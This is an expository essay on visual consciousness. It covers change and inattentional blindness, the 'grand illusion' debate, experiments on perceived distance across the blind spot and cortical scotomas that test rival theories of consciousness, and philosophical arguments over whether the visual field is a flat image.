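A missed change and a missed object are different kinds of evidence about experience. To notice a change, a person has to remember how things were and compare that with how they are. Someone shown two photographs in turn might see both in full detail and fail only to compare them. Simons and Rensink, leading researchers on change blindness, complained that people were confused about what follows from it because it is so counterintuitive.

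Noticing the gorilla requires no comparison, so missing it looks more like a failure to see. But experimenters ask about it afterwards, and people might see an object and immediately forget it because they were not attending to it. *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness* (Rensink, 2025) still treats whether this is blindness or amnesia as an open question.

### How often people think they would notice

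In 2000, Levin and three colleagues asked people whether they would have noticed the changes in the earlier experiments. The participants heard how each experiment worked and looked at still pictures with the change pointed out. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports an overall predicted success rate of 83 per cent for changes that 11 per cent of people had actually detected.

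Comparing predictions with scores shows an error about visual ability more directly than the playing-card test does. The card test relies on people's surprise, whereas this comparison requires no assumptions about how the scenes looked. People may well misjudge their abilities partly because any change seems obvious once somebody has pointed it out, but that would explain the error rather than cast doubt on it.

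Beck and colleagues then compared predictions with performance on the same pictures, which showed rooms and tabletops with between 4 and 11 objects. A picture appeared for two seconds, then a blank for a fifth of a second, then a second picture in which one object had been replaced by another, such as a clock by a framed picture. Some participants knew that they had to find a change. Others were looking for a pair of spectacles and learned about the change only afterwards. This second group missed more changes, especially in crowded scenes. Separate groups, who knew what the change would be, predicted how well they would do at each task. They expected to do equally well at both, however many objects there were. When the experimenters stressed the difference between the tasks, the predictions improved but were still inaccurate.

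Brian Scholl and his colleagues found that people who accepted that they were prone to change blindness still underestimated how much they missed.

In *The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion*, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen (not the Cohen of the headset study) offers a simple explanation of why people are so confident that they notice what goes on around them. They notice many things in a day and have no record of the ones they miss, so everything they can remember confirms the belief. The child with the refrigerator light had the same problem with his evidence. Jonathan Cohen also finds the belief in American courts, where a rule of evidence admits hearsay if the speaker described an event while perceiving it or immediately afterwards.

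### The grand illusion

Several researchers drew a much larger conclusion than that people overrate their ability to notice things. They started from O'Regan's (1992) *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception*, which suggested that vision can manage with an instrument as poor as the eye because the outside world serves as a memory store. The brain does not have to keep a detailed copy of a desk, because the desk is still there and a person can find out about any part of it by moving her eyes. If she wonders what colour the stapler is, she looks and finds out almost at once. She therefore never catches herself without an answer, which makes her feel that she sees the whole scene in rich detail. O'Regan called that feeling a kind of illusion.

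O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë illustrated the idea with touch. If you hold a bottle with your eyes shut, your fingers touch it at a few separate points, but you seem to feel a whole bottle.

The flicker experiments appeared to confirm that people retain very little of what they see. In 1995 Susan Blackmore and her colleagues wrote that we believe we see a complete, uniformly detailed picture, but the brain may hold only a brief image and a sketchy description. They concluded that the richness of our visual world is "to this extent, an illusion". Philosophers and psychologists came to call this the grand illusion.

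The supposed illusion is that people are wrong about their own experience. They are not wrong about the world, since desks and landscapes really are full of detail. Supporters of this claim reason that people could experience a scene in full detail only if their brains represented all that detail, and that missed changes show their brains do not. They conclude that people do not experience scenes in full detail, although it seems to them that they do.

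In *Beyond the Grand Illusion*, Noë, Pessoa and Thompson (2000), who had earlier written together on filling-in, object to nearly every step. They argue that the first step repeats the mistake, familiar from the blind spot, of assuming that whatever a person sees must have a matching picture in her brain. In their view, seeing is something a whole animal does over time, by looking here and then there, so a person who has looked around a room has seen its detail, whether or not her brain has built a model of it.

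They also acknowledge that the second step goes beyond the evidence, because the brain might hold a good deal of detail that never reaches memory or speech. Jonathan Cohen cites supporting evidence that people's eyes rested longer on the changed part of a scene even when they could not say what had changed.

Their main objection is to the last step. They ask the reader to look out of a window with a steady gaze. Things towards the edge of view are harder to make out, so the scene does not seem equally clear throughout. But the viewer sees that the world outside is detailed all over, and she is right. If someone asks her where the detail seems to be, she will place it in the street, not in her head, and a glance will confirm that it is there. So ordinary perceivers are under no illusion about their experience. Change blindness surprises them, as a good conjuring trick does, because they thought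 they would notice what happened in front of them.

Jonathan Cohen reached much the same conclusion. He writes that ordinary people have beliefs about trees and train schedules but none about visual representations, so they can hardly have false ones. They do believe that they will notice large things in plain sight, which is false in some conditions, as is the belief that they can compare the lengths of two lines by eye. He grants that people hold the first belief more deeply, which is why they find it much harder to accept that they missed the gorilla than that a line illusion fooled them.

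By 1998, in *No evidence for neural filling-in*, O'Regan thought that vision was perhaps not an illusion after all, though he still denied that it was "pictorial". He and Noë now agreed about most of the mechanism but still disagreed about whether the feeling of richness misleads anyone.

Noë later described the feeling more positively, saying that a person experiences the parts of an object she can't see, such as the back of an apple, "as accessible" because she expects to see them if she moves. Cavedon-Taylor (2018), in *Sensorimotor expectations and the visual field*, objects that she equally expects to see the back if the apple rolls over while she sits still, so her own movements may not be what matters. The objection has less force for the fine print on a page, because the page won't move into the centre of her gaze by itself. If she expects to be able to read the print, she expects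 to do so by moving her eyes to it.

### What people say when asked

Noë and colleagues base their reply on what it is like to look out of a window, which is itself a visual report. Others have asked people about this experience, and the answers only partly support the reply.

Most of the people Schwitzgebel questioned agreed that their view had a clear centre and a hazier edge. Noë and colleagues would expect this, and it counts against Blackmore's claim that we think we see a uniformly detailed picture. But most of them also said at first that a large area looked sharp, and later took it back. Unless they had meant only that nothing there looked blurred, they were wrong about their experience in the way that Noë and colleagues deny, though the error was smaller than the phrase "grand illusion" suggests.

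Levin and his colleagues asked people to explain their predictions. Some said that the change would "just pop out", and many thought that a person could notice an object change without attending to it. Fewer than 15 per cent mentioned memory. If people believed that they carried a detailed picture of the scene in their heads, we would expect more of them to mention remembering it and checking it against the new view. Their answers give some support to Noë against Dennett, who held that "we are all theorists" and tend to assume there is more in the brain than there has to be.

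But people were still overconfident when Levin and his colleagues told them that more than an hour would pass between the two views. This is harder for Noë and colleagues to explain. Looking at the world shows people only how things are now. If somebody swapped a scarf an hour ago, they can't look at the old scarf again, and there is no flicker to alert them to the swap. Anyone who expects to notice must be relying on a memory of how the old scarf looked, even if she has no theory about where she keeps it. So people do overestimate how much they remember, but they could still be right about how a scene looks while they are looking at it.

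People's surprise at their own failures to notice does not settle the matter either. *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* suggests that this surprise may come from overrating their perceptual skills combined with false beliefs about mental representations. The first is Noë's explanation and the second is close to Dennett's. To separate them, researchers would have to ask people who have never heard of change blindness whether the whole scene seems to be present at once, and what they mean by "present". Levin asked people only what they would detect.

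### Asking people to guess

The most common interpretation of these experiments is that people who say they missed the gorilla did not see it at all. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation in five experiments with more than 25,000 people recruited online.

The first experiment followed a design by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock. A cross flashed for a fifth of a second, and participants said which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, on one side of the display. The experimenters asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and 107 of the 374 said no. They then told these people there had been a line on the left or the right and asked them to guess which side. If they had been guessing blindly, about half would have been right, but 68 of the 107 (64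 per cent) were.

In another experiment, people who said they had noticed nothing guessed the line's colour correctly 58.5 per cent of the time. In the last and largest experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted bouncing squares. The 2,339 people who said they had not noticed it did slightly better than chance at identifying its colour and shape, equivalent to about 52 per cent correct for colour and 55 per cent for shape. They did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on.

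The experimenters also measured how cautious people were about saying "yes", by showing some of them nothing extra and asking the same question. In the last experiment, 71 per cent of those shown the shape said that they had noticed something, as did 7 per cent of those not shown it. Signal detection theory, which Phillips also used in the debate over blindsight, uses these two figures to estimate how much the shape raised people's internal signal and how strong that signal had to be before they said "yes". The shape raised it by about 2 units on average, where one unit is the standard deviation of its random variation. A neutral observer would say "yes" to any signal above 1 unit, half the average increase, but these people said "yes" only above about 1.45.

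With the neutral standard, about 84 per cent would have reported the shape, so misses would have fallen from 29 per cent to 16, and 16 per cent would have reported a shape when there was none. On this model, then, nearly half of the misses occurred because people used a strict standard. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may do so because they doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, fear a follow-up question they can't answer, or worry that the experimenter will think they neglected their task.

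Strictness can also be sensible, since someone who has just watched several trials with nothing odd in them has good reason to distrust a faint impression. If she then says "no", she is sincerely reporting her conclusion that nothing was there.

The journal printed its referees' objections beside the paper. One referee calculated how far the guesses reduce the rate of blindness. In the first experiment, 39 people guessed wrong, so about 39 of the 68 correct answers were probably luck. Counting the other 29 people, who had some information, as having seen the line lowers the rate from 29 to 21 per cent. In the last experiment, the same correction changes it by less than 3 points. Nartker and colleagues replied that this treats seeing as all or nothing, whereas they think it comes in degrees.

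The referee also questioned the most striking result, which came from 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing but still did better than chance at saying which side the line was on. Of these, 18 were then highly confident of the side, and 14 of the 18 were right. The referee thought that these 18 had misread the questions, and that the effect would probably vanish without them. A small effect might remain. If the group was not strongly biased to one side, about 121 of the 204 chose the correct side, and leaving out the 18 would leave about 107 out of 186, or 58 per cent, which is only just distinguishable from chance.

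Another referee pointed out that many experiments, including the headset study, already ask several questions before counting anyone as blind. Nartker and colleagues reply that most of these are further yes-or-no questions, and that people may be reluctant to take back a first answer. The same referee asked whether correct guesses might come from signals that never become conscious. Nartker and colleagues accept that this is possible, but argue that a correct deliberate judgment about a feature is evidence of conscious sight unless there is good reason to think otherwise. How a reader interprets these guesses will depend largely on her view of blindsight, since Pöppel, Held and Frost's patients also guessed correctly about things they said they could not see.

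### What a "no" is worth

Missed objects have been among the main evidence for the sparse view of experience, and for the stronger claim that people experience only what they attend to. Both arguments assume that people who say "no" when asked if they noticed the object did not experience it at all. That assumption is less safe if people who say "no" can still guess the object's features slightly better than chance, and if they tend to be cautious about saying "yes". These findings don't show that experience is rich, because someone can do slightly better than chance at guessing that a shape was orange without having seen it clearly. Nartker and colleagues suggest that unattended things may enter vision only as part of a summary of the scene.

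The results cause trouble for the other side as well. If some of the people who said "no" had a faint experience of the line, they understated their own experience, whereas Schwitzgebel's wide report, if it is mistaken, overstates it. People who say that a whole desk looks sharp and people who deny seeing a red line are making the same kind of judgement, so defenders of rich experience who trust the first group need to explain why they distrust the second. Those who believe in the grand illusion need to explain why they trust the denials but not the reports of a sharp desk.

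In Lau's experiments, people who knew what to look for and expected it to appear said "yes" too readily to faint patterns at the edge of their view, so people are not always cautious about saying they saw something. Their standard for "seen" seems to vary with the question and the situation, which makes it risky to compare reports from different experiments as if everyone meant the same thing by the word.

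Nobody can tell from these results whether a particular "no" from one of the 107 people in the first experiment was false. A participant who saw a flash of red and thought it came from the computer screen could truthfully say that they had noticed nothing unusual. The same person might have said yes if asked whether they saw anything red.

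## Distance and size judged across a gap

Whether a person says she saw a red line depends partly on what she counts as seeing, but her answer to a question about distance depends less on this. If she holds her gaze still while one dot appears on each side of her blind spot, she can say whether the dots look closer together than two dots elsewhere, and an experimenter can check her answer against the distances on the screen.

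If the blind region still takes up room in what the observer sees, two dots on either side of it should look as far apart as they are. If the scene closes up over the region, as Helmholtz suggested, the dots should look closer together than they are, by as much as the width of the gap.

### Sewn up or filled in

German-speaking physiologists of the nineteenth century, including Volkmann, Wittich and Helmholtz, studied this question. In 1912 C. E. Ferree and G. Rand published a study of the "spatial values" of the area around the blind spot and of its "associative filling in". A spatial value is, roughly, the position that a point on the retina contributes to what a person sees. If the mind fills the gap by association, with more of whatever surrounds it, the points on either side can keep their positions, but if those points are seen next to each other, there is no gap to fill.

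Tripathy, Levi and colleagues (1995), in *Perceived length across the physiological blind spot*, tested three explanations by measuring how long bars look when they cross the blind spot. On the associative explanation, a bar should look its true length. On the second, the two sides of the blind spot lie next to each other in the cortex, so every bar should look too short by the same amount. The third adds that the area around the blind spot has stretched to make up for the loss. The error should then depend on the bar's length, since a longer bar covers more of the stretched area.

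Seven observers compared a bar that ran through the blind spot of one eye with a bar at the same place in the other eye's view, and said which was longer. The bars through the blind spot were 7° to 14° long. If the blind spot is 5° high and the visual system closes the gap completely by joining its edges, a 7° bar should look 2° long and a 14° bar 9° long. But the errors were smaller than 1° for every observer and every length. Observers also judged length about as precisely as people do elsewhere in peripheral vision, where two bars have to differ by about a fifth for people to tell which is longer.

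These results rule out a blind spot whose opposite edges appear to touch, but not a mild contraction, because an error just under 1° is up to 14 per cent of a 7° bar. The observers also received feedback, so they might have learned to correct for a bar that looked too short. But they would have needed to know which bar was in the blind spot, and people can seldom tell which eye an image came from.

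Tripathy and colleagues took their results to support the associative explanation. A later paper by a group that includes Tripathy, *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026), described this study and a 1996 follow-up with dots as favouring a compensating mechanism. Both explanations are compatible with little or no distortion, so the change in interpretation matters less than it might seem.

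A bar is also a poor test of how people judge empty space, because they see it continue through the blind spot. Two separate dots placed well clear of the blind spot's edges avoid this problem, because there is no line between them to complete.

### Why the space in between might matter

A person could work out the distance between two dots in at least two ways. One is to locate each dot and subtract. A dot 21° from the point of gaze and another 11° out in the same direction are 10° apart, whatever lies between them. The other is to add up the space between them, as someone does when pacing out a field. A hole in the visual field between the dots would disrupt only the second method.

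Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a much larger role to the space in between. It holds that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a physical system, such as a part of the brain, and that each part of the experience must correspond to a part of that structure. This is close to the doctrine that Pessoa and colleagues criticised as analytic isomorphism, although Tononi looks for the match in how cells can affect one another, not in their activity at the time.

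Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, including Tononi, apply the theory to the experience of an empty dark screen in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021). They describe the experience as made of countless "spots", regions of every size and position. Each spot includes smaller ones and lies within larger ones, and neighbouring spots overlap and join into bigger spots. They argue that to see two spots as a certain distance apart, a person must experience all the spots between them, because otherwise "the distance would collapse". This argument rests on introspection about empty space, and anyone who thinks that people judge the distance between two dots by locating each one can reject it.

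The theory needs something in the brain with the same structure, and its proponents suggest a grid of cells, each connected to its neighbours, like the sheet of cells in V1. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* how this works in simplified models. Only groups of connected neighbours count as units, because any other group could be divided in two without cutting a connection. These units overlap in the same way as the spots.

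Damage should matter because it reduces the number of unbroken runs of cells. A row of seven cells contains 28 such runs, from single cells up to the whole row. If the middle cell dies, two rows of three remain, with six runs each, or 12 in all. In a flat sheet, the cells around a hole still link its two sides, so space would not split in two, but there would be fewer spots between one side and the other. On this theory, a person with such a hole should therefore experience less space there, without noticing that any is missing.

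A silent cell that could fire still counts as part of the grid, so people can experience empty, featureless space. Losing cells or the sideways connections between them, however, should change the experience.

Applying this to the blind spot takes an extra step, because the patch of V1 that corresponds to the blind spot is intact. As Abbatecola and colleagues describe the theory, the patch serves only one eye, so the sideways connections of its cells may differ from those of the cells around them, and there appears to be less cortex for this region than for others at the same distance from the point of gaze. If so, it may feel as if there is less space there.

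### Theories that predict little or no contraction

The two rival theories belong to the same family as the predictive coding model that Raman and Sarkar used. Both hold that people perceive what the brain's internal model of the world predicts, after incoming signals have corrected it.

Karl Friston's active inference holds that conscious perception depends on sampling the world, for example by moving the eyes or shifting attention. The model that guides this sampling describes the layout of the world, not the layout of the cortex. A hole in the cortex should therefore leave people's judgements of distance accurate on average, but the judgements should vary more because the brain gets less information from around the hole.

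According to Cyriel Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism, experiencing space does not require action. People experience space because the brain combines signals from the eyes with signals about the position of the eyes and head, partly in areas well beyond V1. To judge the distance between two dots, the brain can use information along a route around the blind spot as well as the incomplete information along the straight line between them. The information from the route around the blind spot should correct most, perhaps all, of the error from the straight line.

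Proponents of all three theories are testing them against one another in an adversarial collaboration called INTREPID. The theorists may not change their predictions once an experiment has started, and a second laboratory repeats each experiment, according to *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025), a description of the project by its funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The table gives the predictions for distances across the blind spot, with the theorists' confidence in each.

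| Theory | Eye whose blind spot lies there: distance | Same eye: precision | Other eye: distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | looks shorter (medium) | lower (medium) | looks shorter (low) |
| Active inference | unchanged (medium) | lower (medium) | unchanged (high) |
| Neurorepresentationalism | unchanged or slightly shorter (high) | unchanged or lower (medium) | unchanged (medium) |

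Lower precision is expected under both active inference and integrated information theory, so finding it would not help to choose between them. For integrated information theory, this expectation comes from general reasoning about how people make judgements, not from the theory itself. The important difference is in the predicted distances.

### Three tests at the blind spot

Abbatecola and colleagues published their plan in January 2026. Because any effect may be small, it calls for 32 people in each of three experiments, more than most blind spot studies use. The University of Glasgow runs the experiments and York University in Toronto repeats them.

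Participants wear glasses with one red and one green lens. The experimenters adjust the screen colours for each person until each lens hides one colour. They can then show the same thing at the same place to either eye, as in the patch experiments of Ehinger and colleagues. A camera tracks the eyes, and the computer cancels any trial in which the gaze strays more than 2° from the central cross.

In the distance experiment, a person sees two pairs of dots in quick succession and says which pair is closer together. One pair, the fixed pair, always has the same separation. In half of the conditions it spans the blind spot with 2° to spare on either side, so for a blind spot 6° wide the dots are a little over 10° apart. The other pair lies above or below the blind spot. Its separation shrinks by half a degree each time the person says the fixed pair is closer together and grows by the same amount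 each time she says the opposite, so it settles around the value at which the two separations look equal. The computer also shifts the fixed pair slightly inwards or outwards at random, so that nobody can answer from the position of the inner dot alone.

In the second experiment, which tests how people judge area, a dashed circle appears around the blind spot or above it, and the person adjusts a circle around the point of gaze until the two look the same size. The dashes jump back and forth because a still circle might fade from view. The circle is only 1.5° wider than the longest side of the blind spot, so its edge clears the border by about 0.75° there. The gaze, however, may drift by up to 2° before the computer intervenes. The experimenters also ask people to cancel a trial if part of the circle disappears, but the brain may fill in the missing part before they notice.

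In the third experiment, a dot flashes at four places in turn, beside the inner edge of the blind spot or higher up, and seems to move along a path. The participant says whether the path curves towards or away from her point of gaze. If space is drawn in towards the blind spot, a straight path beside it should look slightly bent.

### Patients with damage to the cortex

A scotoma caused by a stroke is a more direct test of integrated information theory, because part of the grid is missing. Haun and colleagues, whose protocol appeared in November 2026, aim to recruit 24 patients per group and a similar number of control participants, in Madison and Boston. They want patients with either a small hole near the centre of the measured visual field or a quarter of the field missing. They exclude patients with hemianopia because they could not place dots on both sides of the gap.

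Proponents of integrated information theory are most interested in small holes in the visual field, because a patient with one sees normally in every direction around the gap. They expect the largest effects on judged distance and size there.

A few patients with gaps near the centre of gaze have described a "thin man" effect, in which things that span the gap look compressed. Haun and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to assess how large the space across a cortical scotoma appears, in two patients looking at vertical lines.

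In the new experiment, the patient sees two dots for about four-tenths of a second, one on each side of the scotoma. After a pause of the same length, she sees two dots in a part of her visual field that works normally, and says which pair was further apart. In half the trials, the normal pair comes first. A second task uses three dots in a triangle. For patients whose scotoma is surrounded by working vision, a third uses a ring of dots around it. Patients may rely on whichever impression makes most sense to them.

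The comparison dots start as a mirror image of the dots around the scotoma. The computer then spreads them out or draws them together around their midpoint:

x_standard = δ(x_default − x̄) + x̄

Here *x_default* is a dot's starting position, *x̄* is the average position of the dots, and δ is a scaling factor that runs from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, with δ = 1 leaving the dots where they started.

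Suppose a patient's scotoma lies to the left of her point of gaze, between a dot at 5° and a dot at 15°, which are 10° apart. The comparison dots start at 5° and 15° on the right, and their midpoint is 10°. At δ = 0.8, the inner dot moves to 0.8 × (5 − 10) + 10 = 6° and the outer one to 0.8 × (15 − 10) + 10 = 14°, so they are 8° apart. If the patient then picks each pair as the wider one equally often, her point of subjective equality is δ = 0.8, and the distance across her scotoma appears 20 per cent shorter.

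If the scotoma is 6° wide and all of the shrinkage happens there, it takes up only 4° of the space she experiences. If it took up no space at all, the 10° pair would match dots 4° apart, at δ = 0.4. That is below the computer's normal range, so the experimenters would have to shift the range, as their plan allows.

The method should easily detect a contraction of 20 per cent. Haun and colleagues simulated a patient with a discrimination threshold of about 10 per cent who completed 300 trials, and the estimates of δ had a standard deviation of 0.038. They write that the method would detect a shift of 0.063 in 95 per cent of cases, which seems optimistic. With a true shift of that size, about 95 per cent of estimates would fall on the correct side of zero, but only about half would be significant in the usual one-sided test.

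Haun and colleagues also acknowledge a confound in the design. When a patient has lost a quarter of her visual field, the missing part usually reaches the vertical midline, so dots on either side of it must lie in different halves of the field, while the comparison dots both lie in one half. The two halves send their signals to opposite sides of the brain, so a patient might misjudge the distance across the missing part because it crosses the midline, whether or not any space is missing. They will use symmetrical arrangements where they can, mainly for patients with a hole in the field. If the control participants judge the same asymmetrical arrangements, their answers should also show how much crossing the midline matters.

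Patients could also use the edges of the screen, which remain visible, to judge where each dot is. This would make their answers more accurate without making the distance look longer.

### What the results could show

No results from either study had appeared by December 2026. Abbatecola and colleagues had expected theirs by the end of 2025. The University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page lists the laboratories and the leaders of each experiment but no findings. Haun and colleagues were still recruiting patients when they submitted their protocol.

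If most patients judge distances across the scotoma to be too short, that will support integrated information theory. It would also mean that a patient who says "I see no gap" could be right that her experience has no gap but still misjudge the size of the scene in front of her. If most patients show no shift, that will support active inference. Haun and colleagues would count a contraction in some patients but not in others as support for neurorepresentationalism. None of the theories predicts that distances across the scotoma will look too long.

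The mixed outcome is the hardest to interpret. Strokes damage different amounts of cortex in different places, so proponents of integrated information theory could also expect some patients to show a larger contraction than others. Haun and colleagues expect a lot of variation for this reason and plan to study each patient individually. Their rule for deciding which theory each pattern supports was not among the predictions the theorists registered in advance.

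Abbatecola and colleagues acknowledge that no theory predicts how large the effect should be at the blind spot. Tononi's side predicts that space will look smaller but does not say by how much. Pennartz's side allows for a "modest" contraction, defined as one that only just reaches statistical significance. But significance depends on the number of people and trials as well as the size of the effect, so a 3 per cent contraction might count as modest with 32 people and strong with 300, and both sides could claim it as support.

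Barrett and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to integrated information theory, make a criticism that may help explain why it predicts no size. The theory's formulas need the probability of a system's next state given only its present state. In brains, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formulas give no definite answer. Nobody has calculated the theory's quantities for any real physical system, only for small models made of simple units. Barrett and colleagues count the explanation of felt space as an achievement, because in such models one can find the structure just by checking which groups of cells are connected. But the models do not show how many degrees of the visual field a patient should lose when a stroke destroys a particular piece of V1.

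If there is no contraction at the blind spot, Tononi's side could drop the assumption that the connections in that patch of cortex are different and keep the rest of the theory. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, a review by proponents of all three theories, distinguish predictions that follow from a theory's core from those that depend on such extra assumptions. This defence is weaker for the patient study, because the cortex there is damaged. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, predict that the regions around a cortical scotoma should be "sewn together", and write that failing to find such effects would count against the theory.

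However, Ellia and colleagues also predict that the way space feels may change without any change in what people can do. If patients judge the distances correctly, someone could therefore argue that they still experience less space and are judging by locating the dots and subtracting. Tononi has made that argument harder to use by registering a prediction about the judgements themselves. A positive result would be open to a similar doubt, since a patient who matches a 10° distance with an 8° one might be underestimating a distance that looks no shorter to her.

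## Whether the visual field is a flat image that we see

An experimenter who asks a patient how far apart two dots look assumes that the dots appear to her in a space of some kind. People often describe that space as a picture. In 1739 David Hume thought philosophers agreed that all visible bodies "appear as if painted on a plain surface". If that is right, a woman who describes her visual field while looking at her desk is describing a flat image before her mind. The image would have a shape and edges, and either would or would not have a hole at the blind spot. If there is no such image, she may still be describing something, but the question of whether the image has a hole has no answer.

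### From a coin to an ellipse

The best-known argument for an inner image begins with a tilted coin or a table. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1912 that a rectangular table, seen from almost anywhere, looks as if it had two acute angles and two obtuse ones. As Alsmith (2011), in *The Structuring Body*, recounts, Russell thought we overlook this because we judge the real shape so unreflectingly that "we come to think we actually see the real shapes". With a coin, the argument goes like this:

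1. A round coin, seen at an angle, looks elliptical.
2. When something looks elliptical to a person, she is aware of something that is elliptical.
3. The coin is not elliptical.
4. So she is aware of something other than the coin.

Russell called this other thing a sense-datum, and held that we infer the coin from it. The argument then extends to all seeing, because a coin seen face-on looks no more "directly present" than a tilted one.

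For Russell and G. E. Moore, sense-data were shaped patches of colour, distinct from both the surfaces of objects and states of mind. Hatfield (2011) makes this point in *Philosophy of Perception and the Phenomenology of Visual Space*, correcting recent writers, who often assume that sense-data were meant to be mental. On Russell and Moore's view, every act of seeing involves three things (for example, a person, a coin and a patch), when two might be enough.

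The argument depends on step 2. Howard Robinson later gave the name "Phenomenal Principle" to the general version, the principle that if something appears to a person to have a sensible quality, she is aware of something that does have it. C. D. Broad gave the main reason for believing it in *Scientific Thought* (1923). He asked why the penny should look elliptical, and not some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before the mind.

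Even if the principle is true, it implies only that we see an item with whatever shape things appear to have, and things usually appear solid. H. H. Price recognised this in *Perception* (1932), where he wrote that when he looks at a tomato he can doubt nearly everything about it, but not that there exists a red patch that is round and somewhat bulgy. To conclude that we see Hume's painted surface, one has to add that things really look flat.

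### Must anything be elliptical?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that a person who says a tilted plate "looks elliptical" is comparing it with an elliptical plate seen face-on, not describing an elliptical thing. The two plates can look alike without a third object that is elliptical. Ryle also objected to treating sensations as things we observe. If observing a plate requires having sensations, then observing those sensations would require further sensations, and so on without end. The inner theatre that Dennett criticizes faces the same difficulty.

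In lectures published as *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), J. L. Austin saw nothing puzzling in a thing being one way and looking another. If somebody disguises a church as a barn, we see a church that looks like a barn, and nobody thinks there must also be a barn that we are really seeing.

Sense-datum theorists can reply that "looks like a barn" is a matter of classification, whereas shape and colour are present in the experience itself. But Dennett's principle about representations applies to shape and colour too, since a brain can represent an outline as elliptical without containing an ellipse. The same reply works against Broad. The penny looks elliptical and not square because the person's visual system represents that shape, or something near it.

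However, if the tilted plate looks like an elliptical one, it must do so in some respect, and Ryle did not explain which.

### Gibson's field and Mach's drawing

The psychologist James Gibson thought that people can see in two ways, and in *The Perception of the Visual World* (1950) he explained how to switch between them. He told readers to fix their eyes on one point in the room, perhaps with one eye closed, and look at the scene as a perspective draughtsman would, as patches of colour divided by contours. They would then notice what he called the *visual field*. It is oval, about 180° wide and 150° high, clear in the middle and vague further out. Within it, the far side of a table is shorter than the near side, and the whole field sweeps across the room when the eyes move.

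Ordinarily we notice none of this. We see the *visual world*, in which the table is rectangular, things lie behind one another at various distances, and nothing moves when we glance about. The world also has no edge. (In much the same spirit, the philosopher Michael Martin, whom Cavedon-Taylor discusses, holds that we experience what we see as part of a larger space.)

The usual illustration of the visual field is a drawing by the physicist Ernst Mach in *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886). It shows what he saw with his left eye as he lay on a couch with his right eye shut. The ridge of his eyebrow arches over the top, the side of his nose borders the right side, and part of his moustache appears at the bottom. Inside this frame, his body stretches away towards his feet, with the room beyond.

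Mach's drawing cannot be a record of one steady gaze, although people tend to recognise it at once. He drew the whole room in much the same detail, which he could not have seen without moving his eye. The drawing also does not mark where his blind spot fell. He must have looked from one thing to another and combined the results on paper. Schwitzgebel says people do roughly the same when they report that a whole scene looks sharp. Mach thought that a flat drawing could represent only what one eye sees.

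### Which flat image?

Anyone who thinks the coin's elliptical look belongs to a flat image has to specify which image. Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Do Things Look Flat?*, considers the natural answer that a thing's look is its outline projected towards the eye onto an upright plane. On such a plane, a coin turned 45° away from the viewer makes an ellipse 71 per cent as high as it is wide. But then a hat seen from above also looks elliptical, an orange looks like a disk, and a book on the desk looks like a hexagon. Philosophers who say the coin looks elliptical might not want to say that everything looks flat. The problem is easy to miss with a coin because coins are nearly flat.

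A plane also distorts sizes. On a plane 57 cm away, a coin that spans 1° covers 1 cm if it is straight ahead but nearly 4 cm if it is 60° to the side, because the lines of sight strike the plane at a slant. People do not report that things look four times as wide 60° to the side as they do straight ahead.

Projecting onto a sphere centred on the eye removes this distortion, but a circle then projects as a curved shape with no exact name, not as an ellipse. The theory also implies that the world looks hollow, like the inside of a ball. Schwitzgebel could almost accept that, but not when he held a large flat object a foot from his face. A coin also projects as a circle onto the ceiling and as a different ellipse onto each of many other planes. We can work out all these shapes by looking at the coin, and it is unclear why one of them should be its appearance.

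He reports that a coin at 45° looks to him "just plain circular, in a three-dimensional space". At 80° he begins to feel inclined to say that it looks elliptical, and he doesn't know whether to attribute this to the experience, his concepts or his skill at introspection.

### Does the special attitude find the field or make it?

Looking at a scene as a draughtsman does might reveal something that was in experience all along, as a person may suddenly notice a clock that has been ticking for an hour. Alva Noë holds a similar view: he thinks a tilted coin always looks both round and, from the viewer's position, elliptical.

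If a flat image were always present, however, people should be able to read shapes and sizes off it when they attend to it, and they do this badly. Robert Thouless found in 1931 that people who tried to match the projected shape of a tilted object chose a shape between the projected one and the real one. People also match visual angles poorly unless the two things are side by side in view. In Hatfield's example, a hand held a foot and a half from the face can fill as much of the view as a window eight or ten feet away, yet we hardly ever notice that they match.

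Some philosophers conclude that the pictorial attitude creates the flat appearances that people report when they adopt it. Robert Briscoe suggests that we imagine a flat surface that would exactly cover the object and then attend to the shape that surface would need. John O'Dea argues that the ellipse comes from a brief, unstable switch to another interpretation of the scene, like the switches people experience with ambiguous figures. On his view, painters bring on this switch deliberately, and it is not part of normal seeing. Gibson moved toward a similar position in his 1952 reply to the psychologist Edwin Boring. He treated the visual field as a pictorial way of seeing that depends on a person's attitude, and as an alternative to ordinary perception rather than its basis.

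People's poor matches to projected shapes don't prove that the visual field isn't a flat image. People could have a flat image and describe it badly, just as they may see clearly only in a small central area and describe that badly. But training has different effects in the two cases. When people learn to attend to the outer part of their view, their descriptions come to fit their inability to read print there. When they learn to see like a draughtsman, their matches still fall short of the projected shape.

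### Wax, photographs and stereoscopes

Schwitzgebel suspects that people call a tilted coin elliptical because they would paint it as an ellipse. If so, writers who did not compare vision with pictures should have described tilted coins differently, so he looked for two periods in which writers did not make that comparison.

Plato and Aristotle compared perception to the mark that a signet ring leaves in wax, which matches the ring part for part, whatever angle anyone views it from. Epicurus also used this comparison and held that our impressions have the same shape as the objects. In the Greek texts he read, Schwitzgebel found no clear case of a philosopher saying that viewing angle distorts the way things look, although they discussed other puzzles about the senses.

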